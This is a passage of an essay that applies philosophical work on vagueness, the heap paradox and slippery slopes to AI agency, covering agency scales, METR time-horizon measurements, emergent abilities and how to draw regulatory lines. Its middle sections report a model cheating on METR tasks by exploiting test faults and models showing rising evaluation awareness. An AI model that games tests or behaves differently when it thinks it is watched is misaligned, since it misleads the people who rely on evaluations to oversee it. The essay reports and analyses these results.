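The line-up students saw all five men at once, but people meet AI systems one after another, usually with the more capable ones later. This order could affect their judgements in two opposite ways. Suppose 15 colour patches run from green to blue, and people who see them in random order start saying "blue" at about patch 8. People who start at the green end might stick with "green" until patch 10, which psychologists call hysteresis. Or they might exaggerate the difference from where they began and start saying "blue" at patch 6, which is called enhanced contrast.

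Égré, de Gardelle and Ripley (2013), in *Vagueness and Order Effects in Color Categorization*, ran two studies to look for hysteresis, the tendency to stay with the first category for longer. Subjects sorted coloured squares near the boundary between green and blue, or between yellow and orange, as the colours changed in order from one category towards the other. The researchers expected hysteresis but mainly found the reverse, both when subjects chose between two colour names and in a second task. Subjects who started with green, for example, tended to switch away from it early.

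Raffman has reported both hysteresis and enhanced contrast. Her *Vagueness, Hysteresis, and the Instability of Color* describes an experiment in which the same speakers applied vague words differently when only the order of the cases changed. The colours and lighting stayed the same, so the variation must have come from the speakers. The two sets of results don't conflict, because each effect may appear under different conditions. But they provide no simple rule for predicting which way a sequence will shift people's judgments.

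A common worry is that people will get used to each small improvement in AI and fail to notice when a system has become an agent. In the row from M0 to M1000, that would be hysteresis. Someone who followed the row upward might still say "not an agent" at M600, while a newcomer would call M600 an agent. With enhanced contrast, the follower would switch before the newcomer, perhaps at M400, because that system seems so unlike the phone keyboard. The colour studies are evidence against assuming that gradual change always makes people slow to react. They don't show that people will react early to AI, because subjects judge colours by eye in a single laboratory session, whereas people judge AI systems over years and partly by reasoning about what the systems do.

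Raffman draws a much stronger conclusion from the order effects. She argues that if colours are what ordinary colour words name, and people apply those words differently depending on order, then colours can't be physical or otherwise objective. Someone might argue in the same way that there is no objective fact about which systems are agents. An epistemicist would answer that the words have fixed boundaries and that the order merely leads some people to misplace them. Even if Raffman is right about colour, the first and last patches reflect measurably different light. Similarly, M1000 can rent premises and M0 can't, whatever order people judge them in.

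### Rare cases and common ones

People's verdicts can also shift when the mix of cases changes. In experiments published in *Science* in 2018, David Levari, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues asked people to judge a long series of dots that ranged from purple to blue. When blue dots became rare, people began to call some dots blue that they would earlier have called purple. When threatening faces became rare, people began to see neutral faces as threatening, and when unethical research proposals became rare, they began to object to harmless ones. This happened even when the researchers warned people about the effect or paid them to resist it.

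As agentic AI systems become more common, the reverse might happen, and the word "agent" might narrow. Suppose, as an extreme example, that Ana calls a system an agent if it belongs to the more agentic half of the systems around her. When those systems are spread evenly from M0 to M600, her line falls at M300, and M500 is an agent. Some years later, they are spread evenly from M400 to M1000. Her line is now at M700, so she calls M500 an ordinary tool, although M500 hasn't changed. At both times she would report that half of all systems are agents, so her reports would not reflect the steep rise in agency.

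Real people are unlikely to follow such a crude rule. Other pressures could also broaden the word's meaning, as might happen if companies advertised every chatbot as an agent. But the example shows why steady public judgments are weak evidence that the systems have stayed the same.

Commonness and order may also have opposite effects. A person who meets increasingly capable systems might call one an agent early, because it contrasts with the systems she started with, and later stop calling it one when such systems are everywhere. Correcting her judgments for both effects would require knowing how strong each one is.

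### What a test with AI systems would need

Participants in these experiments judged men's heights, the distance between two shapes, colours, faces and research proposals. None of them judged machines, so applying the results to AI agency is an extrapolation. The extrapolation is most plausible for quick verdicts about a single feature, such as how long a system runs unsupervised. It is less plausible for agency as a whole, because agency has several dimensions and Alxatib and Pelletier deliberately used only words that depend on one scale.

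A direct test would give people short descriptions of systems like those in the row. One group would read them from weakest to strongest, another from strongest to weakest, and a third in random order. Further groups would see mostly weak systems or mostly strong ones, and everyone could answer "both" or "neither". Researchers could then measure how far the point where people switch from "not an agent" to "agent" shifts between groups. A survey that asks once whether a well-known chatbot is an agent, or whether it is aware, can't show this because it records only one judgment per person about one case.

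If people judge AI agency the way they judge colour, recognising an agent on sight is a poor way to detect a threshold. Observers could disagree about M500, change their minds after seeing a few stronger systems, and answer differently when someone rephrased the question. Their judgments would be least stable in the grey zone, but that instability doesn't support the claim that the two ends of the series are alike. The students split almost evenly over the man of 5′11″ but had no such trouble with the men of 5′4″ and 6′6″, and a tape measure would have given the same five heights whatever order the men were measured in.

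## What measurements of AI systems show about gradual change

No one can measure agency directly, but researchers have built scales for grading it and tests that measure parts of it. The heap argument requires a single series in which each AI system barely differs from the one before. M0 to M1000 form such a series only by stipulation. The scales and test results give some idea of whether real systems do.

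### Scales and minimum conditions

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define their six levels of autonomy by how far a person has to stay involved:

| Level | What the system can do |
|---|---|
| A.0 | Act only as the person in charge dictates |
| A.1 | Carry out one automated task, with everything else under direct oversight |
| A.2 | Carry out a range of tasks while a person stays ready to take over |
| A.3 | Do most tasks independently, but rely on a person for critical decisions |
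| A.4 | Do all tasks independently in certain circumstances, with oversight outside them |
| A.5 | Do everything without oversight or control |

The levels look distinct, but the words "range", "most" and "critical" make their boundaries vague. The paper mentions a possible measure of efficacy, a system's power to affect its surroundings, that runs from 0 to 1, and divides it at 0.33 and 0.67. These cutoffs are stipulated, and a system at 0.66 has almost the same influence as one at 0.67.

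They also grade four real systems on all four of their dimensions:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet equals or beats ChatGPT-3.5 on every dimension, so it ranks higher under any weighting. The Waymo car beats Claude on autonomy and efficacy but loses on generality, because it only drives. Three of the six possible pairs can't be ranked without choosing weights. Adding the levels puts Waymo ahead of Claude by 14 to 13, but counting generality three times puts Claude ahead by 19 to 18. Adding levels is itself dubious, since nobody has shown that the step from A.2 to A.3 is as large as the step from A.3 to A.4.

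Other researchers use different dimensions. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) uses five, including learning and adaptation. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Wissuchek and Zschech, 2025) treats "agenticness" as a spectrum and also includes adaptability. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel have no separate dimension for learning, so a system that never learns from experience would score lower on the other two scales but not necessarily on theirs.

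Some recent proposals treat agency as a matter of degree above a minimum. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, requires five elements: perception, intent, limits on what the system may do, feedback, and a capacity to weigh what matters in a given situation. A system that lacks even one is not an agent, however capable it is. Above that minimum, agency depends on how fully each element is present. The proposal is theoretical and includes no data. The minimum is vague, because each element need only be present "in part", and it is hard to say whether a program that retries a failed download partly has feedback.

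Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, look for the floor inside the system, because outward behaviour can mislead. They sort systems into three classes:

- Class I systems turn inputs into outputs without memory.
- Class II systems have memory but follow fixed rules.
- Class III systems have rules that change as a result of their own activity.

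Kagan and colleagues hold that only Class III systems can be agents, though not all of them are. This excludes thermostats, as most people would expect. But the classes are hard to apply. The paper lists on/off thermostats under Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats, which also just switch the heating on and off, under Class II. Language models are a more serious difficulty. The internal settings of a deployed model normally stay fixed, which suggests Class II. But the text it has already produced affects how it handles later text, and someone could describe that as a change in its rules. M1000 might therefore meet or fail the Class III requirement depending on the description, even though it does the same work.

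Even a sharp minimum would probably not be the threshold that worries people. Many simple animals seem to meet Kagan and colleagues' condition because they adjust their reflexes with experience, but none of them could defeat humanity.

### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, publishes the best-known series of measurements. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the "50% time horizon", which is how long human experts take on tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long a model can work alone, and that AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel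 suggest this kind of measure as a stand-in for goal complexity, so it covers at most one of their four dimensions, in a few fields.

METR gives each model about 230 tasks, several times each, and fits a curve to the results. For a task that takes a person *t* hours, the predicted chance of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose that *h* is 12 hours and *β* is 0.6. The model then has an 82% chance on a one-hour task, 60% at six hours, 50% at twelve and 40% at twenty-four. Nothing in particular happens at twelve hours. METR could have chosen another percentage, and it also reports an 80% horizon, which in this example would be only 71 minutes.

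The formula always gives a smooth curve, but performance on individual tasks often isn't smooth. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. So a 50% success rate usually means that a model can do some tasks and not others, not that it has an even chance on each one.

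In its January 2026 update, METR used a larger set of tasks to revise its estimates for models released since 2023, and in its March 2026 analysis it examined how far the results depend on choices made in the calculation. The estimates below come from several stages of this work, so they are only roughly comparable. Those for GPT-4, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 predate a correction that lowered recent models' figures by up to 20%.

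| Model | 50% time horizon | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 3.5 minutes | The correction affected early models less |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 3 h 34 min | 2 h 17 min on the older set of tasks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (2025) | 2 h 42 min | 75 to 350 minutes, on the older set |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 5 h 20 min | Upper bound about 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 11 h 59 min | 7 h 11 min on unpublished tasks alone |
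| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | At least 16 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The estimate rose about 200-fold in three years, from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023, with a 95% interval from 104 to 158 days. At that rate the estimate grows by roughly half a per cent a day, which resembles adding grains to a heap, and about sevenfold in a year.

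Companies don't release a model every day, though, and the estimate more than doubled between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which came out about three months apart. The true step may have been smaller, because Opus 4.5's upper bound reaches 12 hours and much of the gain came from a few published machine-learning tasks. (Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them.) Opus 4.5 failed every attempt at one of these tasks and Opus 4.6 succeeded on every attempt, so these neighbouring models differed as much as they could in that ability. METR had called the earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max an "incremental improvement" and its result on-trend, but the top of its interval is more than four times the bottom. Tolerance requires that neighbouring models barely differ, and the figures are too uncertain to show this.

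The measurements are especially uncertain for long tasks. METR had human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. A model's estimated horizon can also fall when its performance improves. If Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve would have become steeper.

AI systems do worse on messier work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that from March to October its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In October the agents still failed slightly more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, which are far shorter than METR's horizon for models released months earlier. These figures show that one company's research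 is harder for AI than METR's clean, self-contained tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further and takes such figures as proof that benchmark trends badly mislead people about real work. But the success rate on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks still doubled in seven months. It also depended heavily on the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing certain server code.

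### Measures that rose faster

Other measures have moved much more abruptly. When the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best score among leading models was about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with the foundation's standard set-up. In percentage points, scores rose by 30 in about four months and then by 32 in six weeks, which looks like a take-off.

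The same three scores appear to grow steadily when expressed as odds. A score of 0.5% means odds of about 1 to 200. The odds grew about 86-fold by July and almost fourfold more by September, roughly tripling each month in both periods. Three results from two companies can't establish a law, and neither percentages nor odds are the single correct scale. Differences near 0% and 100% look smaller in percentages than in odds.

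Measures of evaluation awareness, a form of situational awareness, have the same difficulty. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) trained probes on 15 models with between 0.27 and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. The signal that separated test prompts from ordinary ones grew smoothly with model size. The heap argument relies on gradual series like this one, but probe results are only weak evidence of awareness.

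Another measure is how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research described a training run in which this rate rose from 2% to 20.6%. A tenfold rise within one run suggests that a lot can change between two releases. But the rate misses any awareness a model doesn't put into words. A lower rate in a later model could mean that the model was less aware of being tested, or just that it mentioned this less often.

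Anthropic uses its own models to rate how much its Claude models contribute to its AI research. It says the share of work that Claude "leads", under human supervision, rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. A gradual change in Claude's role could produce a rise this large, because "leads" marks a threshold on a graded scale. Suppose that Claude's role varies from task to task along a bell curve, and that "leads" begins 2.4 standard deviations above the average. Only 0.8% of tasks qualify. If the average then rises by the same small amount each month for six months, the share becomes 1.8%, 3.5%, 6.4%, 11%, 17.5% and finally 26%, more than thirty times where it started.

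Separate evidence on the speed of Anthropic's progress shows a smaller change. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data, although before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. In informal polls, employees estimated their own speed-up at up to 12 times, which METR treated as very weak evidence. The rough doubling in pace and the rise in share from under 1% to 26% can both be accurate because they measure different things.

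### How scoring makes progress look sudden

Steady progress can produce a sharp curve. Suppose a task has 50 steps, the system must get every one right, and errors are independent. A system that is 90% accurate at each step then completes the task with probability 0.90^50, or about 0.5%.

| Accuracy per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.5% |
| 0.92 | 1.5% |
| 0.94 | 4.5% |
| 0.96 | 13.0% |
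| 0.98 | 36.4% |
| 0.99 | 60.5% |

Someone who tests only whole tasks would see success on a long task stay near zero for a while and then rise rapidly. On a two-step task, raising per-step accuracy from 90% to 99% would lift success from 81% to 98%, which would not look like a leap. Correcting errors can also produce a rapid rise. If a system with 90% accuracy per step learns to catch and repair four of every five mistakes, only 2% of its steps remain wrong, and its success on a 50-step task rises from about 0.5% to 36.4%.

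This calculation is central to an older dispute. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models scored near chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called an ability "emergent" if it was absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these leaps came from the scoring. On arithmetic problems, for example, models in the GPT-3 family seemed to improve suddenly when only a completely correct answer counted, but improved smoothly when nearly correct answers earned partial credit. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the supposed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scores. The researchers also made image-processing networks appear to gain abilities suddenly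 by choosing a suitable score.

Wei answered that for many tasks the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters. For example, 37 is of little use to someone who asks for 15 + 23. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) compared models by how well they predicted text, rather than by size. They found that on some tasks, even with smooth scores, performance stayed at the level of guessing until prediction passed a certain point. So the 2023 paper explains many apparent leaps but does not show that all of them are artefacts.

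I think "mirage" is also a misleading word for the leaps that scoring does explain. In the 50-step example, per-step accuracy improves smoothly, but a system that finishes the job 60% of the time is useful or dangerous in a way that a system finishing it 0.5% of the time is not. People who know the per-step accuracy may still be surprised by what the system can do, unless they also know how many steps the job has and how many errors it tolerates.

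### Three estimates for one model

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a scoring rule can matter. When METR's June 2026 report tried to measure its time horizon, METR found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same set-up. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits faults in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. It calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

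| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Far beyond the reliable range |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that, by the usual rule, Sol is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. By the most generous rule, it can complete tasks that take a person nearly seven working weeks. At a doubling time of 129 days, the gap between the two results equals about 19 months of progress. Leaving out the runs where it cheated is not a sensible compromise, because that removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval is about five and a half years of full-time work.

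METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. Counting cheating as failure estimates how well the model does a task as its author intended, while counting it as success estimates how often the model can obtain a pass by any means. The stricter figure is more useful to someone who wants to use the model for work. The number of cheating runs is itself evidence of what a model might do when rules obstruct it.

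The strict rule can even lower a model's score for behaviour that looks like more agency, because a model that ignores the intended method and finds its own way to pass is pursuing a goal through actions it selects itself. "Cheating" is also a vague word. Copying a hidden answer is a clear case, but a shortcut that the task's author never thought to forbid may be borderline, so reviewers have to decide what counts as cheating before they can plot any point on the curve.

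### Curves and thresholds

Whether progress looks gradual depends as much on the choice of models as on the choice of scoring rule. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that a chart of public models can make progress look steady except for one leap at Claude Mythos, but that adding Anthropic's unreleased models shows a general acceleration instead. ("RSI", or recursive self-improvement, means AI systems speeding up the development of their successors.) The public may see a jump where the company's staff saw a series of smaller steps. Even if the steps between released models are too large for tolerance to hold, the steps inside a company might be small enough.

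A smooth curve of scores also can't show that danger increases smoothly. Suppose the 50-step task is harmful, one success is enough, and the system can make 100 independent attempts. At 90% accuracy per step, the chance of at least one success is 40%, and at 92% it is 79%. The success rate of single attempts rises only from 0.5% to 1.5% over the same range, so someone watching that rate might conclude that the system had barely changed. The success curve becomes steep at a lower per-step accuracy when the system can make repeated attempts, and the number of attempts is not a property of the model.

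A sudden jump in a score is also weak evidence of a threshold, because scores can jump while the model stays the same. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one set-up and 99.9% with another on the same day. GPT-5's time horizon rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes when METR changed its tasks. A jump is more likely to reflect a real change in the model if it appears under several scoring rules and on new tasks, and other abilities change with it.

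The curves are much better evidence about the ends of a series than about any point within it. Every reasonable treatment of the data puts Claude Opus 4.6 more than a hundred times ahead of GPT-4 in time horizon, even if we count only the unpublished tasks. The two models really do differ, however gradual the progress between them was. But no point on the curve marks where agency began. The first critical try also depends on how well people could resist a system that turned against them, which the tests don't measure.

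Researchers have begun to test abilities that are harder to score. METR's September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 used only five tasks, including one on judging conceptual arguments. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. A score of zero on such a task could mean that the models are nowhere near succeeding, or that they get most of the steps right and fail on the last few. Grading the parts of each design separately would help distinguish these cases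 before the overall score starts to rise.

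## When a line drawn across a grey area is justified

Since test scores don't show where agency begins, anyone who wants a rule that applies only to AI agents has to stipulate a line, and someone will call it arbitrary. That complaint can mean at least three things:

- There is no special reason for putting the line at this exact point.
- There is no good reason to have a line at all.
- The people who drew the line chose it in bad faith, for reasons they wouldn't admit.

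### The exact point, the line and the motive

There is no special reason to set a speed limit at exactly 30 miles per hour. Anneli Jefferson's review *Slippery Slope Arguments* repeats the common observation that 28 or 32 might save just as many lives, and that this doesn't matter as long as the limit is in the right region. A car's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so a car at 32 carries about 14% more energy than a car at 30, but a car at 60 carries four times as much, and 60 would be a bad limit outside a school. A voting age of 18 is similar. Nobody gains political judgement overnight, and 17 or 19 would be defensible, but 5 or 60 would not.

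LibreTexts' *Drawing the Line* points out that we usually don't need to make a vague word precise, and that we could never learn words like "bald" if we had to know the exact number of hairs. Someone who proposes an exact line should therefore explain why one is needed. Speed limits are justified because drivers need to know in advance what the police will punish. A law that no household may own more than 30 books would have no good reason behind it, and changing the number to 40 wouldn't help. A law that requires a licence for every AI system above M500 also needs a purpose, such as making sure that someone can shut the system down.

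Whether a line is drawn in bad faith depends on the motive for choosing it. Suppose the company that makes M650, the strongest system on the market, persuades officials to put the line at M660 so that M650 escapes the rule. In the invented figures used earlier, the grey zone runs from M300 to M700, so this line is no worse as a classification than one at M500, but the motive is objectionable. Vagueness makes this easier because whoever chooses among many equally defensible points can pick the one that suits them. It would be suspicious if the line moved up each time the company built something stronger, or if nobody could say what purpose it served. Officials can reduce the danger by settling the purpose and the acceptable range before they know which systems will fall on which side.

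Even an honest official who chose M500 would have no special reason to prefer it to M501, so the lack of such a reason is not evidence of bad faith.

### Reasonable but not uniquely reasonable

In *Which slopes are slippery*, first published in 1985, Bernard Williams (1995) answers the complaint that any exact cutoff is arbitrary. He distinguishes two kinds of slippery-slope argument. A "horrible result" argument objects to the outcome at the end of the slope. For example, opponents of in vitro fertilisation have argued that it produces spare embryos, which scientists will want to experiment on for longer and longer until they are experimenting on developed embryos. An "arbitrary result" argument objects to starting down the slope at all, because any stopping point partway down would be no better than its neighbours.

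Williams replies that if there is a good reason to treat the two ends differently, and the only workable way is to draw a line, then it is reasonable to draw one somewhere, even though any line will separate two cases that hardly differ. Drawing it in a particular place can be reasonable but not uniquely reasonable, because another place would have done as well. Someone who refuses to draw any line until she finds the uniquely right place will treat both ends alike, which is worse than any line in the grey area.

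A person just on the wrong side of a line can still feel wronged. Someone who turns 18 the day after an election can't vote in it, though someone almost the same age can. Williams's argument shows that any line would leave someone with this complaint, so the complaint isn't a reason to prefer a different line. Her loss could still be serious, and if it is, that may be a reason to let people apply for exceptions or to use something other than a single line.

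A reasonable line may also fail to hold. Hugh LaFollette points out in *Living on a Slippery Slope* that people may slide from one case to the next even when the cases are logically distinct. Williams described how this can happen, using an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. The forger Han van Meegeren sold increasingly bad imitations of Vermeer. Each new picture seemed to fit because experts compared it with a group of "Vermeers" that already included his earlier forgeries. They saw how bad the latest ones were only when they removed all the forgeries from the group.

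Experiments by Adam Corner, Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford, described in Jefferson's review, suggest that ordinary classification can drift in the same way. Participants decided whether a region deserved Outstanding Natural Beauty status based on its number of wild animal species. Some who had said no then learned that a region with a similar number of species had received the status, and a significant number changed their answer. The researchers acknowledged that moral decisions seldom involve such convenient numbers.

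Officials who grant exemptions from a licence rule for AI systems can guard against this drift by comparing each new system only with the original group of unlicensed systems, not with systems exempted later. M600 might look much like M599 but very different from M500.

David Enoch argues in *Once You Start Using Slippery Slope Arguments* that warnings about such drift rely on our being bad at keeping to distinctions. But if we are bad at that, we will also confuse good slippery-slope arguments with bad ones, which gives us a slippery-slope argument against using slippery-slope arguments. A warning is therefore more useful if it explains why a particular line is likely to move. *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule* also points out, about the limit on embryo research, that being able to move a limit doesn't put us on a slippery slope.

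### The self-torturer

A series of small steps can also be a problem for one person who knows exactly what he is doing. Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, imagined a man who agrees to wear a device that passes electric current through his body. It has settings from 0 to 1000, and the difference between neighbouring settings is too small to feel. The rules are as follows:

- The device starts at 0.
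- At the start of each week he may try out any settings for free, after which the dial returns to where it was.
- He then either stays where he is or moves up by one, and each move earns him $10,000.
- He can never go back down.

In the first week he compares 0 with 1, feels no difference, and takes the money. The same reasoning applies at every later setting. After 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years, he has $10 million and is in such agony that he would gladly give it all back. His preferences are circular, because he prefers each setting to the one before it but also prefers 0 to 1000.

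The self-torturer's reasoning resembles the heap argument, but pointing out the logical error won't help him as much. He already knows that a thousand small steps make a large one, yet at every setting he still prefers to take one more. Quinn wrote that "most of us are like him in one way or another," in a passage that Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013) reproduces.

Quinn's solution is to choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and stick to it. The free trials make this possible. Futility Closet suggests that the man's preferences are consistent over large steps, even though they go in a circle over small ones. He can therefore compare just settings 0, 100, 200 and so on, and might find that he likes 300 best. Picking 300 over 301 would be arbitrary in the harmless sense.

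But when he reaches 300, he will still prefer 301. On the usual theory of practical rationality, it is irrational to forgo what one prefers, and an old plan doesn't change what he prefers now. A defender of Quinn can answer that anyone who follows the usual theory at every step ends up at 1000, which is worse by his own standards than never starting. That is a strong objection to taking all the steps, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with the step from 300 to 301.

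Another difficulty is that he may reach 300 through carelessness, without having made a plan. If only a real plan can give him a reason to stop, he has no reason to stop, although his pain and his prospects are the same as the planner's. He could ask where a sensible plan would have had him stop, but then someone has to explain why a plan that nobody made should count.

Philosophers have tried to justify stopping in other ways. Portmore, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do*, accepts that moving up would always satisfy the man's preferences better than staying put, but argues that it still isn't always what he ought to do. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman, in work reported in The Varsity's *What's a self-torturer to do* (2009), hold that the man's goal of living without too much pain is vague and that no single step defeats it, so he may be allowed to take any particular step without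 being allowed to take them all.

Philosophy, et cetera (2011) suggests asking first which setting would in fact be best. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the pain at setting *n* is as bad as losing 12.5*n*² dollars. His net gain is then

10,000*n* − 12.5*n*²,

which is highest at 400, where it equals $2 million. Moving from 400 to 401 adds $10,000 of money and about $10,013 worth of pain, so it is a mistake, although he can't feel the difference. At 1000 he is $2.5 million worse off than when he started.

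On this model, stopping 20 settings too early or too late costs him only $5,000 out of $2 million, while having no stopping point costs him $4.5 million. Whether the line should be at 400 or 410 is therefore not worth arguing about, but it matters a great deal that there is a line. The model assumes that a pain can get worse without his noticing, which some philosophers deny.

AI companies face a similar choice when they let their systems do a little more without supervision. Each extension earns money and may add a risk too small to notice. Unlike the self-torturer, the companies can usually withdraw a permission. But he can try setting 1000 without committing to it and then return to 0. Nobody can try out a system that might defeat humanity and then go back, so a company would have to choose its stopping point without knowing what the top of the scale is like.

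### Fences that people can agree on

Scott Alexander discussed a harder case in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), in which each step also changes the person taking it. He imagines offering Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to murder. Gandhi would refuse a pill that turned him into a murderer, but keeping 99% of his pacifism seems safe enough, and he could give the money to charity. He might even accept five pills and stop at 95%. But the Gandhi who then decides whether to take a sixth pill cares slightly less about pacifism. If every version of Gandhi is willing to lose five more points, he ends up a murderer.

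Alexander's remedy is a "Schelling fence". The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people who can't communicate may still coordinate on an option that stands out, now called a Schelling point. Gandhi can swear to take only five pills, or give his most valued possessions to a friend with orders to destroy them if he takes a sixth. The second method is safer because after five pills he will want to raise the limit to ten.

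A conspicuous stopping point is easier to keep to than its neighbours, even when it is otherwise no better. In Alexander's example, he is playing a computer game at midnight and tells himself that ten more minutes won't matter. He will think the same at 12:10. If he decides beforehand to stop at midnight and then breaks the rule, he gives up the only stopping time he could believe he would keep to, and he will probably play all night. A resolution to stop at 12:10 would allow ten more minutes of fun but would be harder to keep.

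The same applies to groups. Alexander imagines a country with 51 small religions, each with 1% of the population, and a hostile group of atheists with the other 49%. The government bans one religion at a time, and the others don't object because they never liked the one being banned. If members of banned religions lose their say, then after three bans the atheists are 49 of the remaining 97, a majority, and can ban the rest. The religions needed to defend a rule that protected them all, including those they disliked.

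Governments and companies that would each prefer a slightly different limit on AI agents could have a similar reason to settle for one they can all recognise. But the easiest limit to recognise, "no autonomy at all", would rule out harmless systems along with dangerous ones. Moving a limit also need not lead to abandoning it. Alexander mentions that parts of Europe have banned Holocaust denial for years without going on to ban unpopular opinions in general, perhaps because the exception has become an accepted boundary.

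### Exact rules and open standards

A lawmaker can avoid an exact number by writing a standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed". The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that even ordinary rules have a core of clear cases surrounded by doubtful ones. A sign that forbids vehicles in a park clearly forbids cars, but people may disagree about roller skates. Officials have to use judgement in the doubtful cases, and Hart thought this was partly an advantage, since lawmakers can't foresee every case.

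Frederick Schauer stressed the benefits of rules that leave no room for judgement. A restaurant's "no dogs" rule exists to prevent disturbance, but it excludes quiet dogs and admits noisy children. Every exact rule fails to fit its purpose in some cases. In return, people know what is allowed and don't have to rely on the doorman's opinion. Timothy Endicott answered that precision can be arbitrary. If a law replaced "neglect" with an exact number of minutes that a parent may leave a child alone, it would punish some careful parents and excuse some neglectful ones. In his view, a vague law sometimes serves the rule of law better than a precise one.

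Standards are harder to apply than sharp lines. In his 2003 article on slippery slopes, reprinted in part in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes*, Eugene Volokh mentions the effort of deciding and reviewing cases under a detailed test, and the risk of error when many officials apply it. The United States Supreme Court once came within one vote of abolishing the obscenity exception in free-speech law, partly because the justices found the test so hard to use.

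Vague boundaries can also expand as courts treat each new case like the last. Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman call this kind of process "sorites with precedent" in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*. Their suggestions for coping with slippery slopes include an arbitrary stopping rule and an open-ended one.

The choice between an exact rule and a standard depends largely on how much harm a mistake does. Suppose officials must decide whether each of 1,000 AI systems needs a licence. With an exact rule about hours of unsupervised running, they spend $1,000 per system and get 60 wrong. With a standard that asks whether the system poses an unreasonable risk, they spend $50,000 per system and get 30 wrong. The standard therefore costs an extra $49 million, or about $1.6 million for each mistake it prevents. That is worth paying to prevent a disaster, but not to prevent some needless paperwork.

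Companies can also design systems to fall just outside an exact rule. If a rule covers systems that run for eight hours or more, a company can cut its system's running time to seven hours and 59 minutes without making it any safer. One compromise is to use an exact number only to decide which systems officials examine, and a standard that leaves room for judgment to decide what happens to them. Some AI laws use the amount of training computation as a trigger of this sort.

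### More than one line

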